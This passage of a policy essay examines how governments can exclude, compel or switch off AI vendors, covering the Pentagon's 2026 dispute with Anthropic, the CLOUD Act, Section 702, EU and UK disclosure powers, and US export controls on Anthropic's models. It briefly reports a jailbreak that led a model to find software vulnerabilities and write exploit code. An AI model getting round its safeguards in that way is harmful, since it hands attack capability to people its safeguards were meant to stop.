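The Pentagon had prepared some alternatives before the dispute. It had made agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google in July 2025 and later certified both Claude and xAI's Grok for classified systems (Toh and Ayoub, 2026, *The Business of Military AI*). OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the February designation. Google started by supplying its Gemini tools on unclassified networks (dig.watch, *Anthropic dispute pushes Pentagon toward new AI providers*). By May the Pentagon had its classified-network agreements with the seven American companies.

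Having several vendors in one country thus protected the Pentagon against losing its service, but it also made it easier for the Pentagon to do without the vendor that had refused. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that its deal kept the same limits Anthropic had wanted. Armstrong noted in *The US just blacklisted an AI company. Is yours next?* that the deal relied on references to existing law instead of explicit prohibitions, and that it was unclear whether the substance differed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater".

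A faction could also replace a foreign vendor. If the vendor refuses to help with mass arrests and a domestic one agrees, the faction loses only the time it takes to switch, unless the system is built to require the foreign vendor's approval.

### Why a foreign vendor is easier to exclude

A government has more legal grounds for excluding a foreign vendor than a domestic one. Congress passed section 3252 out of concern about the globalisation of the IT industry, and the Pentagon's early instructions described the threat as foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile elements. Under separate rules based on a 2019 executive order, the Commerce Department can block transactions involving information technology from companies under the control or jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary", such as China or Russia. The department used these rules to ban software from the Russian firm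 Kaspersky in the US.

A French or Canadian vendor is not on that list, but the 2018 law applies to vendors of any nationality. The government's first published exclusion order under it, in September 2025, was against Acronis, a Swiss maker of backup and security software. The order drew far less public attention than the action against Anthropic.

A foreign vendor may not get access to the most sensitive systems. To do classified work for the US government, a company needs a facility clearance, which only companies organised under US law can hold. If the company has foreign owners, they may have to give their voting rights to American citizens whom the government approves. That would defeat the purpose of choosing a foreign vendor as a check on the government, because the owners abroad, who could refuse its orders, would no longer control the company.

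Foreign vendors also have weaker rights in court. Judge Lin suggested that section 3252 omits the usual hearings for contractors because most hostile suppliers are foreign and have no right to due process. It mattered to her reasoning that Anthropic was a domestic company with substantial federal business. A foreign vendor would also struggle to make Anthropic's free-speech claim, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights.

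Some foreign companies still have protection. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit ruled for Hesai, a Chinese technology company that the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company". The court held that the Pentagon should have given Hesai notice and a chance to respond. But the court sent the decision back without cancelling the label, whereas Judge Lin set aside Anthropic's label. A foreign vendor could strengthen its legal position by setting up a local subsidiary with its own staff and contracts, because the subsidiary would have more rights. But a faction could then arrest the subsidiary's staff and seize its assets.

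Anthropic also had many influential supporters. Those who filed briefs supporting it in Washington included retired senior officers, 149 former judges, technology trade associations, and employees of OpenAI and Google, according to Clearinghouse. Fewer former generals would probably defend a company from Seoul or Paris against their own defence ministry. A foreign vendor's home government might defend it, and a threat of trade retaliation could matter to a faction that still needs export markets. In Myanmar, though, majority ownership by the Norwegian state did not save Telenor's business.

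### How long exclusion takes

The best reply is that a faction cannot exclude a vendor instantly or in secret, and the attempt might warn others before a takeover is complete. The American case provides some evidence about the delay.

The Pentagon stopped using Claude in early October, according to a BBC report that 정 summarised in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026). That was about 220 days after the president's order. The Pentagon had planned to finish by the end of August but was late because Claude was part of several systems, including Maven, a platform for sorting and analysing intelligence. Officials were still moving classified work to other models in September, Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

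Other agencies moved far faster. The government's personnel office blocked access to Claude on the day of the president's order, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models within a week. This was probably because they had built Claude less deeply into their work. An office that uses a model as a writing assistant can replace it in an afternoon, while an army that has connected the model to its intelligence systems needs months. A foreign vendor would therefore take longest to replace if many essential systems depended on it, but the buyer would then be more exposed to a cut-off.

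The delay helps only if the vendor can still refuse service during it. Hegseth's order required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, and the president threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the transition. A faction could try to force a foreign vendor to do the same, using its models until the new vendor was ready.

Threatening a vendor's staff is much faster than replacing the vendor. Vodafone complied within hours, and Google gave in about a day after the reported threat to its executive. A faction in a hurry would probably start with threats, so a vendor that wants to keep refusing should keep the people who can change the model, and preferably their families, out of the country.

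A patient faction could also exclude the vendor well in advance. Seven months is a long time during a coup but not in a four-year term. A president who plans to stay in office unlawfully could replace the foreign vendor in his first year, citing national security, and nobody would have much reason to connect this with an election three years later.

### Whether exclusion alarms anyone

The attempt to exclude Anthropic was very visible, partly because the president and Hegseth announced it on social media. Armstrong reported that more than 300 Google employees and 60 OpenAI employees signed letters asking their employers to refuse the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic sued ten days after the president's order, and Judge Lin blocked the measures challenged in her court on 26 March, less than a month after the order.

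Some of the reaction, however, helped the government. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted it because they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment. Companies that see a vendor punished may conclude that something is wrong with the government, but they may also become afraid to refuse its demands.

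The protests and the injunction did not keep Claude in the Pentagon. Judge Lin expressly left the department free to choose other suppliers by lawful means, and in April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. According to MeriTalk, the appeals court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. If a faction excluded a vendor during an armed conflict, even one it had provoked, other courts might be equally reluctant to intervene.

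The resistance was more successful outside the Pentagon. By June, civilian agencies were eager to use Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, and were waiting for the White House to tell them whether they could (Kelley and DiMolfetta 2026, *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*). The attempt to remove Anthropic from the whole government had failed, at least temporarily, because a court intervened and officials still wanted its models. This suggests that a faction would have more trouble excluding a vendor whose models are clearly better than the alternatives.

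Egypt provides some evidence that visible coercion can provoke resistance. In a 2014 article, the political scientist Navid Hassanpour argued that the government's shutdown of phones and the internet on 28 January 2011 made the unrest worse. He argued that it affected people who had taken no interest in politics, drove others into the streets to find out what was happening, and scattered the protests across Cairo. Mubarak resigned two weeks later, but so much else happened in that time that the shutdown's effect is difficult to isolate. The comparison with AI vendors is also limited, because millions of people notice at once when their phones stop working, while few would notice if an interior ministry changed its AI supplier.

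People would also need to see the exclusion as a warning. Governments regularly ban foreign technology, often for good reasons, as many have done with Huawei's equipment and DeepSeek's models. If a faction banned another foreign company, most people would probably assume that the security services knew something they didn't.

A legislature could make the warning harder to miss by requiring public notice and a waiting period before any vendor with the power to block orders loses its role. In the United States, the 2018 act already requires the government, in normal cases, to notify a supplier and hear its response before excluding it, but the Pentagon skipped this step by claiming urgency. The D.C. Circuit ruled that any error was harmless because Anthropic had been able to respond after the exclusion took effect. A notice rule would give little protection against a faction that could declare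 its own emergency, so the power to waive the waiting period would have to belong to someone else, such as a court or a parliamentary committee that includes the opposition.

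## What can one government force a vendor to hand over from abroad?

A government that only wants to know what people ask a vendor's models can use compelled disclosure, a legal order that makes the vendor hand over data it holds. It doesn't need to ban the vendor or threaten its staff. Many states claim the power to demand data that a company stores abroad. The best-known example is the American Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act (CLOUD Act) of 2018.

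### The dispute over Microsoft's server in Ireland

In December 2013, American investigators in a drug-trafficking case obtained a warrant for the contents of a Microsoft email account. The emails were on a server in Dublin run by Microsoft's Irish subsidiary. Microsoft refused to produce them, arguing that an American warrant did not cover emails stored in Ireland. The investigators could have asked the Irish authorities for help under a treaty, but such requests often take months.

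Microsoft lost in the trial court but won on appeal in 2016. American courts presume that a federal law applies only inside the United States unless Congress indicates otherwise, and the appeals judges found no such indication in the Stored Communications Act of 1986, the law behind the warrant. In its petition to the Supreme Court, which the National Security Archive has published, the government argued that subpoena recipients have long had to produce documents under their control, even if they choose to keep them abroad.

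Congress added section 2713 to title 18 of the US Code through the CLOUD Act, in force since 23 March 2018. Under that section, published by GovInfo as *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*, a provider must preserve, back up or disclose customers' communications and records in its "possession, custody, or control", whether they are inside or outside the United States. The Supreme Court then dismissed the Microsoft case because the Act had settled the dispute.

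The test is now whether a company controls the data, not where the data is stored, as Swire explains in *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (2020). American courts understand control broadly. In 1959 a federal appeals court held that a bank controls a foreign branch's records if any of its officers could have them sent to head office for a business purpose. Some courts ask whether the company has a legal right to the data, and others only whether it could get the data in practice.

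In March 2025, Germany's interior ministry commissioned a legal opinion from the University of Cologne on the ministry's own use of American cloud services. A freedom of information request made a redacted version public that December, according to the Swiss legal site datenrecht. The opinion concluded that a German subsidiary and a German data centre do not keep data out of reach of American courts. A court can order the American parent company to instruct its subsidiary to hand over the data, and can impose fines or criminal penalties if the parent refuses.

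### What investigators have to show

Investigators need a warrant to read messages that a communications provider has stored for 180 days or less. A judge must find probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime, and the warrant must specify what investigators may search. *Demystifying the debate on the US CLOUD Act vs European/UK Data Sovereignty*, a paper by three partners at the law firm CMS, points out that these requirements rule out a search of everything a vendor holds.

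For older messages and for files held by a storage or processing service, the statute also allows a subpoena, or a court order based on reasonable grounds to believe that the contents are relevant to a criminal investigation. But the large American providers have insisted on a warrant for all content since 2010, when an appeals court held that the Constitution requires one for email. A foreign ministry probably could not rely on that ruling, because the Supreme Court decided in 1990 that the same constitutional protection did not cover a search of a foreigner's property abroad.

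Information about the customer is easier to get than content. The FBI can demand subscriber, billing and transaction records from a communications provider with a national security letter, which no judge has to approve. It issued 11,158 of these letters in 2023, and many of them forbid the recipient to tell the customer. A faction could learn from such records which members of an opposition party use an AI service and how often, but not what they ask it.

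Investigators can also stop a vendor from deleting records it already has. Under section 2703, as published on GovInfo, a provider must preserve records on request for 90 days while the authorities seek an order, and for another 90 days if they ask again. A vendor's promise to erase a ministry's prompts after a month therefore protects the ministry only until investigators make such a request.

### Objecting because of another country's law

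A provider can ask the court to cancel or change an order that would make it break foreign law. The CLOUD Act sets three conditions for this:

- The provider must reasonably believe that the customer is not an American and does not live in the United States.
- Disclosure must create a material risk of breaking the law of a country that has a data-sharing agreement with the United States under the Act.
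- The court must find that the interests of justice favour cancelling or changing the order.

Only two countries have such an agreement in force, the United Kingdom since October 2022 and Australia since January 2024. A vendor holding a German or French ministry's files therefore cannot use this procedure. It can still appeal to comity, an older doctrine under which courts give some weight to the laws of other countries, but the judge decides the outcome. In 1968 an American bank objected to handing over records from its German branch, arguing that the customer could sue it in Germany. The court weighed the two countries' interests and the hardship to the bank, noted that German law threatened no criminal penalty, and ordered the bank to produce the records. CMS knows of no cloud provider that has needed to test the doctrine under the CLOUD Act.

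The agreements let the police of each country send orders directly to companies in the other, without going through that country's government. Protecting customers was not their main purpose. The US Justice Department told Congress in late 2024 that Britain had sent American companies 20,142 requests in about two years, while the United States had sent 63 to British ones. American companies held most of the data that British investigators wanted, so Britain gained far more from the arrangement.

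### Whether the Act covers AI services

Congress wrote the relevant definitions in 1986, and they don't mention AI. They cover an "electronic communication service", which lets people send and receive messages, and a "remote computing service", which offers the public storage or processing over a network. An AI vendor that receives a customer's files over the internet, processes them and keeps the conversation appears to be a remote computing service. Investigators already act on this assumption. In October 2025 Forbes reported what it called the first known federal warrant for a ChatGPT user's data, issued in a child-abuse case.

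Some companies could argue that the law doesn't cover them. A court held that an airline does not become a remote computing service by running a website for its passengers. According to the University of Cologne opinion, a company that serves only its parent or subsidiary does not offer a service to the public. A vendor that builds a private system for a single ministry might argue that it doesn't offer one either.

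Winning that argument might not help the ministry much. A company outside the definitions can still receive an ordinary subpoena for documents under its control, as the bank did in 1968, and it could no longer rely on the Act's warrant requirement. The ministry would be better protected if the vendor kept no prompts, or could not read them because the ministry held the encryption keys.

### European vendors with business in America

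An American court can compel a company only if the court has jurisdiction over it. If the company's ties to the place where the court sits are extensive and permanent enough, the court can hear any claim against it. Otherwise the court can hear only claims connected with the company's business there.

A US subsidiary is usually not enough to expose its foreign parent to every kind of claim in US courts. In 2014 the Supreme Court refused to let Argentine plaintiffs sue the German carmaker Daimler in California over events in Argentina, even though a Daimler subsidiary sold cars in California. The University of Cologne opinion suggests that a branch office of the European company itself might be enough.

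Claims that arise from American sales need a much weaker connection to the United States. In 2018, a federal appeals court ruled that the American company Plixer could sue Scrutinizer, a German software firm with no American office or staff, in an American court. Scrutinizer's English-language website had brought in 156 American customers and just under $200,000 over about three and a half years. But the case was a trademark dispute about the firm's presence in the American market, so it does not establish that a court could make a German vendor produce a German ministry's prompts, which have nothing to do with the vendor's American customers.

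CMS reads the CLOUD Act more broadly, as covering any European company that sells to American customers. CMS also cites a paper from the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre that suggests a European company might be exposed merely because it employs Americans who have access to the data.

A court with jurisdiction must also be able to enforce its orders. If a vendor has an office in Seattle, a judge can seize its bank accounts and hold its managers in contempt. A vendor with no American staff, assets or customers could ignore the order, although its managers might face penalties if they travelled to the United States. The Paris company in the earlier example would find it hard to refuse even without an American office, because it earns most of its revenue in America.

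A Canadian case shows how a government can use a company's local subsidiary to demand data the group holds abroad. In April 2024 an Ontario court ordered the Canadian subsidiary of OVHcloud, a French cloud company, to give the police account data linked to four internet addresses. The data was on servers in France, Britain and Australia. OVH argued that the subsidiary had no access to it and that disclosure would break French law. In September 2025 a judge ruled that OVH must hand it over anyway, and the company applied for judicial review. If that ruling stands, a European vendor that opens an office in Canada to win customers there may also expose its European customers' data to Canadian court orders.

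### Intelligence collection under Section 702

The Stored Communications Act, which the CLOUD Act extended, is for investigating crimes. A government that wants to read a foreign ministry's files for political reasons would more naturally use its intelligence powers. In the United States, the main intelligence power that works through companies is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act.

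| | Stored Communications Act with the CLOUD Act | Section 702 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Criminal investigation | Foreign intelligence |
| Whose data | Any customer's | That of foreigners believed to be outside the United States |
| Role of the court | A judge approves each warrant | A special court approves general rules once a year |
| Who must comply | Communication, storage and processing services | Almost any service company with access to communications equipment |
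| Objection based on foreign law | By statute for Britain and Australia, otherwise at the court's discretion | None in the statute |
| Position in early December 2026 | In force | Repealed, but existing orders continue until March 2027 |

Under Section 702, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence certify what kinds of information the agencies may collect, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews the certification in secret. The agencies then pick targets by email address or phone number and direct companies to hand over the targets' communications. No judge considers whether a particular target has done anything wrong. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

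The subjects permitted under Section 702 include anything about a foreign country that relates to the conduct of American foreign affairs. If a European trade ministry asked a model to compare negotiating positions with Washington, the exchange would easily qualify. The EU's highest court struck down two agreements on data transfers to the United States, in 2015 and 2020. In the 2020 ruling, it found that Section 702 did not meet European standards of data protection.

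The law defines a provider so broadly that it almost certainly covers AI vendors. In 2022 a cloud computing data centre refused an order, arguing that it was not a communications provider, and the surveillance court agreed. Congress responded in 2024 by adding any service provider with access to equipment that may transmit or store communications. According to the University of Cologne opinion, this wording could include launderettes, hairdressers and dentists. Senator Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate intelligence committee, admitted that the provision was poorly drafted. Congress later narrowed it in part, but datenrecht reports that the exact limits are secret.

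Congress failed to renew Section 702, so it was automatically repealed on 12 June 2026. But orders already in effect remain binding until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), and the surveillance court can still punish a company that disobeys one. The court approved the latest certifications on 17 March 2026, so collection can continue for a year from that date, according to the Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for limits on surveillance. Some lawmakers feared that companies would stop cooperating and sue, but people on all sides of the debate expected such challenges to fail, as McDaniel reported in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026).

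The government has asked Congress to restore the law, and some members want to attach it to the annual defence bill. Opponents such as Senator Ron Wyden want a warrant requirement first, as Sledge reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). The requirement would apply only to searches for Americans' communications, so it would not protect a foreign ministry.

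A ministry would not gain much from a permanent lapse either. The agencies would then generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. This would protect most foreign companies and private citizens, but the agencies could easily show that a foreign ministry is a foreign power, since it is part of a foreign government. They can also collect data outside the United States without any company's help, by exploiting security flaws under a presidential order from 1981.

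### How often American orders reach foreign customers

On 10 June 2025 Anton Carniaux, head of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry into public procurement. A senator asked whether he could guarantee that the American government would never obtain French citizens' data from Microsoft without the French authorities' consent. He said he could not, but that it had never happened. He explained that Microsoft would challenge a request that was not well founded but would have to comply with a valid one.

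His answer drew a lot of attention in Europe, although it only described the law as it had stood since 2018. Other large American cloud companies also say openly they have to comply, according to Techzine's *The challenges for European data sovereignty* (2025).

Lawyers who think the danger is exaggerated put more weight on the second half of his answer. CMS cites Microsoft's and Amazon's own figures. In the second half of 2024, police and prosecutors worldwide sent Microsoft 173 requests for data belonging to its business cloud customers. Microsoft gave American authorities content belonging to five non-American business customers whose data was outside the United States, and none of the five was in the EU or its neighbouring free-trade area. Amazon reports that its cloud division has made no such disclosure about a business or government customer since it began counting in 2020. heise online's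 *US Authorities Have Far-Reaching Access to European Cloud Data* summarises an analysis by three German lawyers, who conclude that organisations can still use Microsoft 365 lawfully because a theoretical risk of access does not by itself make a supplier unreliable.

These figures are good evidence that American prosecutors rarely use the CLOUD Act to read European organisations' files. They are much weaker evidence about intelligence collection, because they cover law enforcement requests, and American law lets companies publish the number of national security orders only in broad ranges. The number of Section 702 targets is also rising, according to an April report from the office of the US intelligence director (ODNI, 2026).

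CMS attributes the low numbers partly to the American government's choice to avoid European business data. It also notes that prosecutors need approval from the Justice Department's international office before they seek data held abroad. But that is an internal rule, which a faction that controlled the department could abolish in a day without changing the statute. The faction would still need a judge to issue a warrant, so the courts would be a more reliable obstacle than past practice.

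### Similar powers in Europe, Britain and China

Replacing an American vendor with a European one may only change which prosecutors can demand the data. The EU's e-Evidence Regulation has applied since 18 August 2026 in every member state except Denmark. It lets authorities in one member state send an order for electronic evidence directly to a company's office or legal representative in another. It covers communication and storage services offered in the EU, even if the headquarters and servers are elsewhere. A company normally has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency, and risks a fine of up to 2% of its worldwide turnover if it doesn't. A judge must approve any order for content, and the crime must generally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years.

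A French judge could therefore demand a suspect's conversations from an American AI vendor with French customers. Complying might break American law, because the Stored Communications Act generally forbids American providers to give content directly to a foreign government that has no agreement with the United States. The vendor can object on this ground, but a court in the country that issued the order decides whether the order stands.

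The regulation has a safeguard against abuse by one member state, but a domestic faction could avoid it. The issuing authority must usually notify the country where it sends an order for content, and that country can refuse on grounds such as a manifest breach of fundamental rights. The authority need not notify that country if the suspect lives in the issuing country and the alleged crime took place there. A faction that had captured a member state's prosecutors and courts could therefore accuse opposition politicians at home of treason and order a vendor in another member state to hand over their conversations. The authorities there might not learn of the order.

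Britain has several such powers. Since 2019 its criminal courts have been able to order people abroad to produce electronic data. In February 2025 the Washington Post revealed that the Home Office had used a more intrusive power to secretly order Apple to make encrypted files accessible to it. Apple let users encrypt their online backups so that even Apple could not read them, and the order reportedly applied to users anywhere in the world. The law forbade Apple from confirming that the order existed.

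Apple withdrew the protection from British users and challenged the order before a tribunal. In August 2025 the US director of national intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. In October the press reported a new order limited to British users' data. Pressure from Apple's home government seems to have narrowed the demand, which suggests that a powerful home government can protect a vendor's customers in other countries. But the original order had gone further than the CLOUD Act, which does not require providers to be able to decrypt the data they hold. The Home Office wanted Apple to change its product so that it could hand over readable data.

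China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is the least specific of these laws. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work and to keep it secret. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to request this cooperation. The law mentions no warrant from an independent judge and no procedure for a company to object because of foreign law. Chinese officials have denied that the law requires companies to break other countries' laws. Foreign lawyers disagree about whether it binds Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.

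That disagreement matters little if the data is already in China. DeepSeek said in its privacy policy in 2025 that it stored its service's user data on servers there. But a company that runs a downloaded DeepSeek model on its own machines doesn't send its prompts to DeepSeek.

A buyer that sends the same files to American, French and Chinese vendors gives three governments a legal way to read them. The EU has proposed assurance levels for cloud services that would account for this exposure to foreign law.

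### What disclosure does not let a state do

Prompts can reveal more than most emails, because people use them to work out what they think. A faction could learn from them which judge is drafting a ruling against it, which officials are asking whether they may lawfully refuse an order, or where an opposition party plans to hold its protests. It could then arrest or dismiss these people before they act. A foreign government could learn how much a ministry is willing to concede in a negotiation.

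Section 2713 requires a provider to preserve, back up or disclose customers' data, but it gives the government no authority to send a vendor's model instructions, retrain it or withdraw it from a customer. It also does not cover the model's weights, because the Stored Communications Act does not extend to a provider's other business data. A model that a ministry has trained on its own documents and stored with a cloud company might be an exception, because it would be one of the customer's files.

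The British and Chinese laws are less clearly limited to reading data. Britain can require a company to alter its product, though only to make access possible, and China's duty to assist intelligence work is vague enough that an agency might use it to demand changes to a model. The American and EU disclosure laws are firmly limited to reading. A faction could use them to collect every question the interior ministry's lawyers had asked a foreign vendor's model, but it would still need the vendor's cooperation to get the model to approve an arrest warrant. A foreign government that had read the same questions would need some other power to stop the model from answering new ones.

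## Can one government switch off a vendor's models in other countries?

The US government can use export controls to switch off a vendor's models in other countries, or at least it acted as if it could in June 2026. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models worldwide.

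### Why the government acted

Anthropic had released the models three days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and refused most requests that might help a hacker. Mythos 5 refused fewer requests and was available only to a small group of approved partners, for finding and fixing weaknesses in software.

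Officials had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get round its safeguards. They used it to make Fable identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to the Reuters story in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Citing one unnamed person, Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that the White House also suspected a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos.

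The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the vulnerability or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. A senior official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. But a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable before its release and approved it.

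In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It argued that if such a jailbreak were reason enough to recall a model, no leading developer could release a new one.

Anthropic later reported that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could reproduce the code that exploited one of those vulnerabilities. If so, the order did not keep this particular ability from foreign intelligence services, which could get it from a Chinese developer. But Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake. The government may also have worried less about the jailbreak in Amazon's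 report than about future ones. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled people, and only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using the same abilities.

### How access returned

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter that weekend asking the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's engineers met officials almost every day.

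On 26 June, Lutnick allowed certain organisations to use Mythos 5 again without a licence, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. He listed the organisations in an annex to a second letter, and the permission also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Anthropic described them as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

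He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable's users regained access the next day, after nearly three weeks without it. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Foreign partners had to wait longer for Mythos 5. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government about restoring their access, although the law no longer required a licence.

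Fable was also slightly different when it returned. Anthropic had worked with the US government on a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and it applies to customers in every country. The change is mild and has a reasonable purpose, but it shows that a government that can switch a model off can also negotiate how it behaves abroad once it is switched back on.

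### A letter to one company

The Commerce Department usually controls an export by publishing a rule that describes the goods and destinations. It can act faster by notifying a company, in an "is informed" letter, that a particular export now needs a licence. The letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation, and the department does not publish it.

The department has fairly regularly sent such letters to stop chips and chip-making equipment from reaching particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letter to Anthropic was far broader because it covered all foreign nationals everywhere, including those living in the United States.

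Lutnick cited two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
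- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, the department's detailed rules under that act, allows it to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about those services. But the firm knows of no precedent for restricting every foreigner on that basis, regardless of country or purpose. Anthropic would have needed a licence to serve even a Danish hospital with no connection to Chinese military intelligence.

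### Is answering a prompt an export?

When someone in Copenhagen asks Fable a question, the model runs in a data centre and sends back text. If that data centre is in the United States, Anthropic may have exported only the answer.

The clearest export would be a copy of the model's weights, but ordinary users never receive them. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that a control on weights alone would mainly affect Anthropic's own foreign staff. Such a control might even have kept some of the researchers who could fix the jailbreak from working on it.

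The government therefore needed access itself to count as an export. For foreigners inside the United States, Lutnick relied on the deemed export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national as exporting it to that person's country. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, letting someone use a model probably doesn't release the technology behind it. The department explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology alone is not a release, because it doesn't reveal how the technology works. A Fable user sees only the model's answers, which don't reveal its weights, design or source code.

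The department had also said in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software over the internet is not an export. Companies relied on these opinions, which were still on its website in June 2026.

The government's best reply may be distillation. A rival can send a model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers, gradually copying some of the original's abilities without seeing the weights. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer translates into the object code it runs. A determined engineer can work backwards from object code to source code, but giving a foreign national object code inside the United States is still not a deemed export. It would be strange if the possibility of laborious copying mattered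 for AI models but not for software.

Rozenshtein suggests that the government could treat some of the models' answers as exports. Export rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items. Those items include some equipment and software for cyber attacks, so working attack code might count. But this would hardly justify cutting off people who use the models for unrelated tasks, such as tax returns. The Harvard essay adds that Lutnick's letter named the two models and did not mention particular answers or the controlled items they might help to develop.

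Congress could settle the matter by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department control foreigners' remote access to controlled American technology. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the department does not yet have this power. If it becomes law, a foreign ministry can no longer rely much on the weakness of the June order, just as Microsoft could no longer rely on its argument about its Irish server after Congress passed the CLOUD Act.

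### The lawsuit

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June. Legion is a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, and some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada. It said that losing the models had caused it "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It argued that the department had exceeded its powers, because using a model over the internet is not a release of technology. It also argued that the models and their answers were informational materials, which a separate law on economic sanctions protects.

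The government withdrew the controls a week later, so the case may never produce a ruling on whether access is an export. Courts usually dismiss a case when they have nothing left to order, although they sometimes make an exception if the same harm is likely to happen again. Challenges to export controls are also hard to bring because the 2018 act exempts export control decisions from the statute people normally use to challenge federal agencies. A customer therefore has to show that the department went beyond its powers or violated the Constitution.

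For nearly three weeks, a legally doubtful order was as effective as a sound one. Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience, and few companies would risk those to test a legal theory. HSF Kramer suggests that other companies may get faster and better results by negotiating with the government than by suing it. That may be good advice for a vendor, but its foreign customers would have nobody to represent them in the negotiations.

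### Would a second American supplier have been enough?

In June 2026, OpenAI's and Google's models stayed online, as did Anthropic's older ones, including Claude Opus 4.8. A foreign ministry that had a contract with another American vendor could have moved its work to that vendor the same evening. Buying from a vendor in another country would have given it little extra protection.

Some customers would still have needed time to switch. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that companies had built the models into sales platforms and programming tools, sometimes set up to adopt the newest model automatically. These companies might also have to check a replacement against their own policies and promises to customers before using it. A second contract allows a quick switch only if the buyer has already tested its systems with the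 second model.

How far this applies to the next cut-off depends partly on why the government chose Anthropic. The company was still fighting the Pentagon in court, Hegseth celebrated the export controls, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. If the order was partly a punishment, a second American vendor that gets on better with the White House would be good protection. But if officials were mainly worried about what the model could do, they would have the same reason to restrict any equally capable American model.

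The government's next move partly supports the second explanation. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed and called the arrangement a short-term step. As a result, most foreign buyers couldn't use the newest model from either Anthropic or OpenAI for a few days, and the same government was responsible for both restrictions.

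They could still use the previous generation. A ministry that uses AI to draft letters would barely notice the difference, but a cyber defence agency might, because attackers could be using better models. An article from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) argued that the cut-off, which was meant to stop attacks on computer systems, had hurt the people who defend them.

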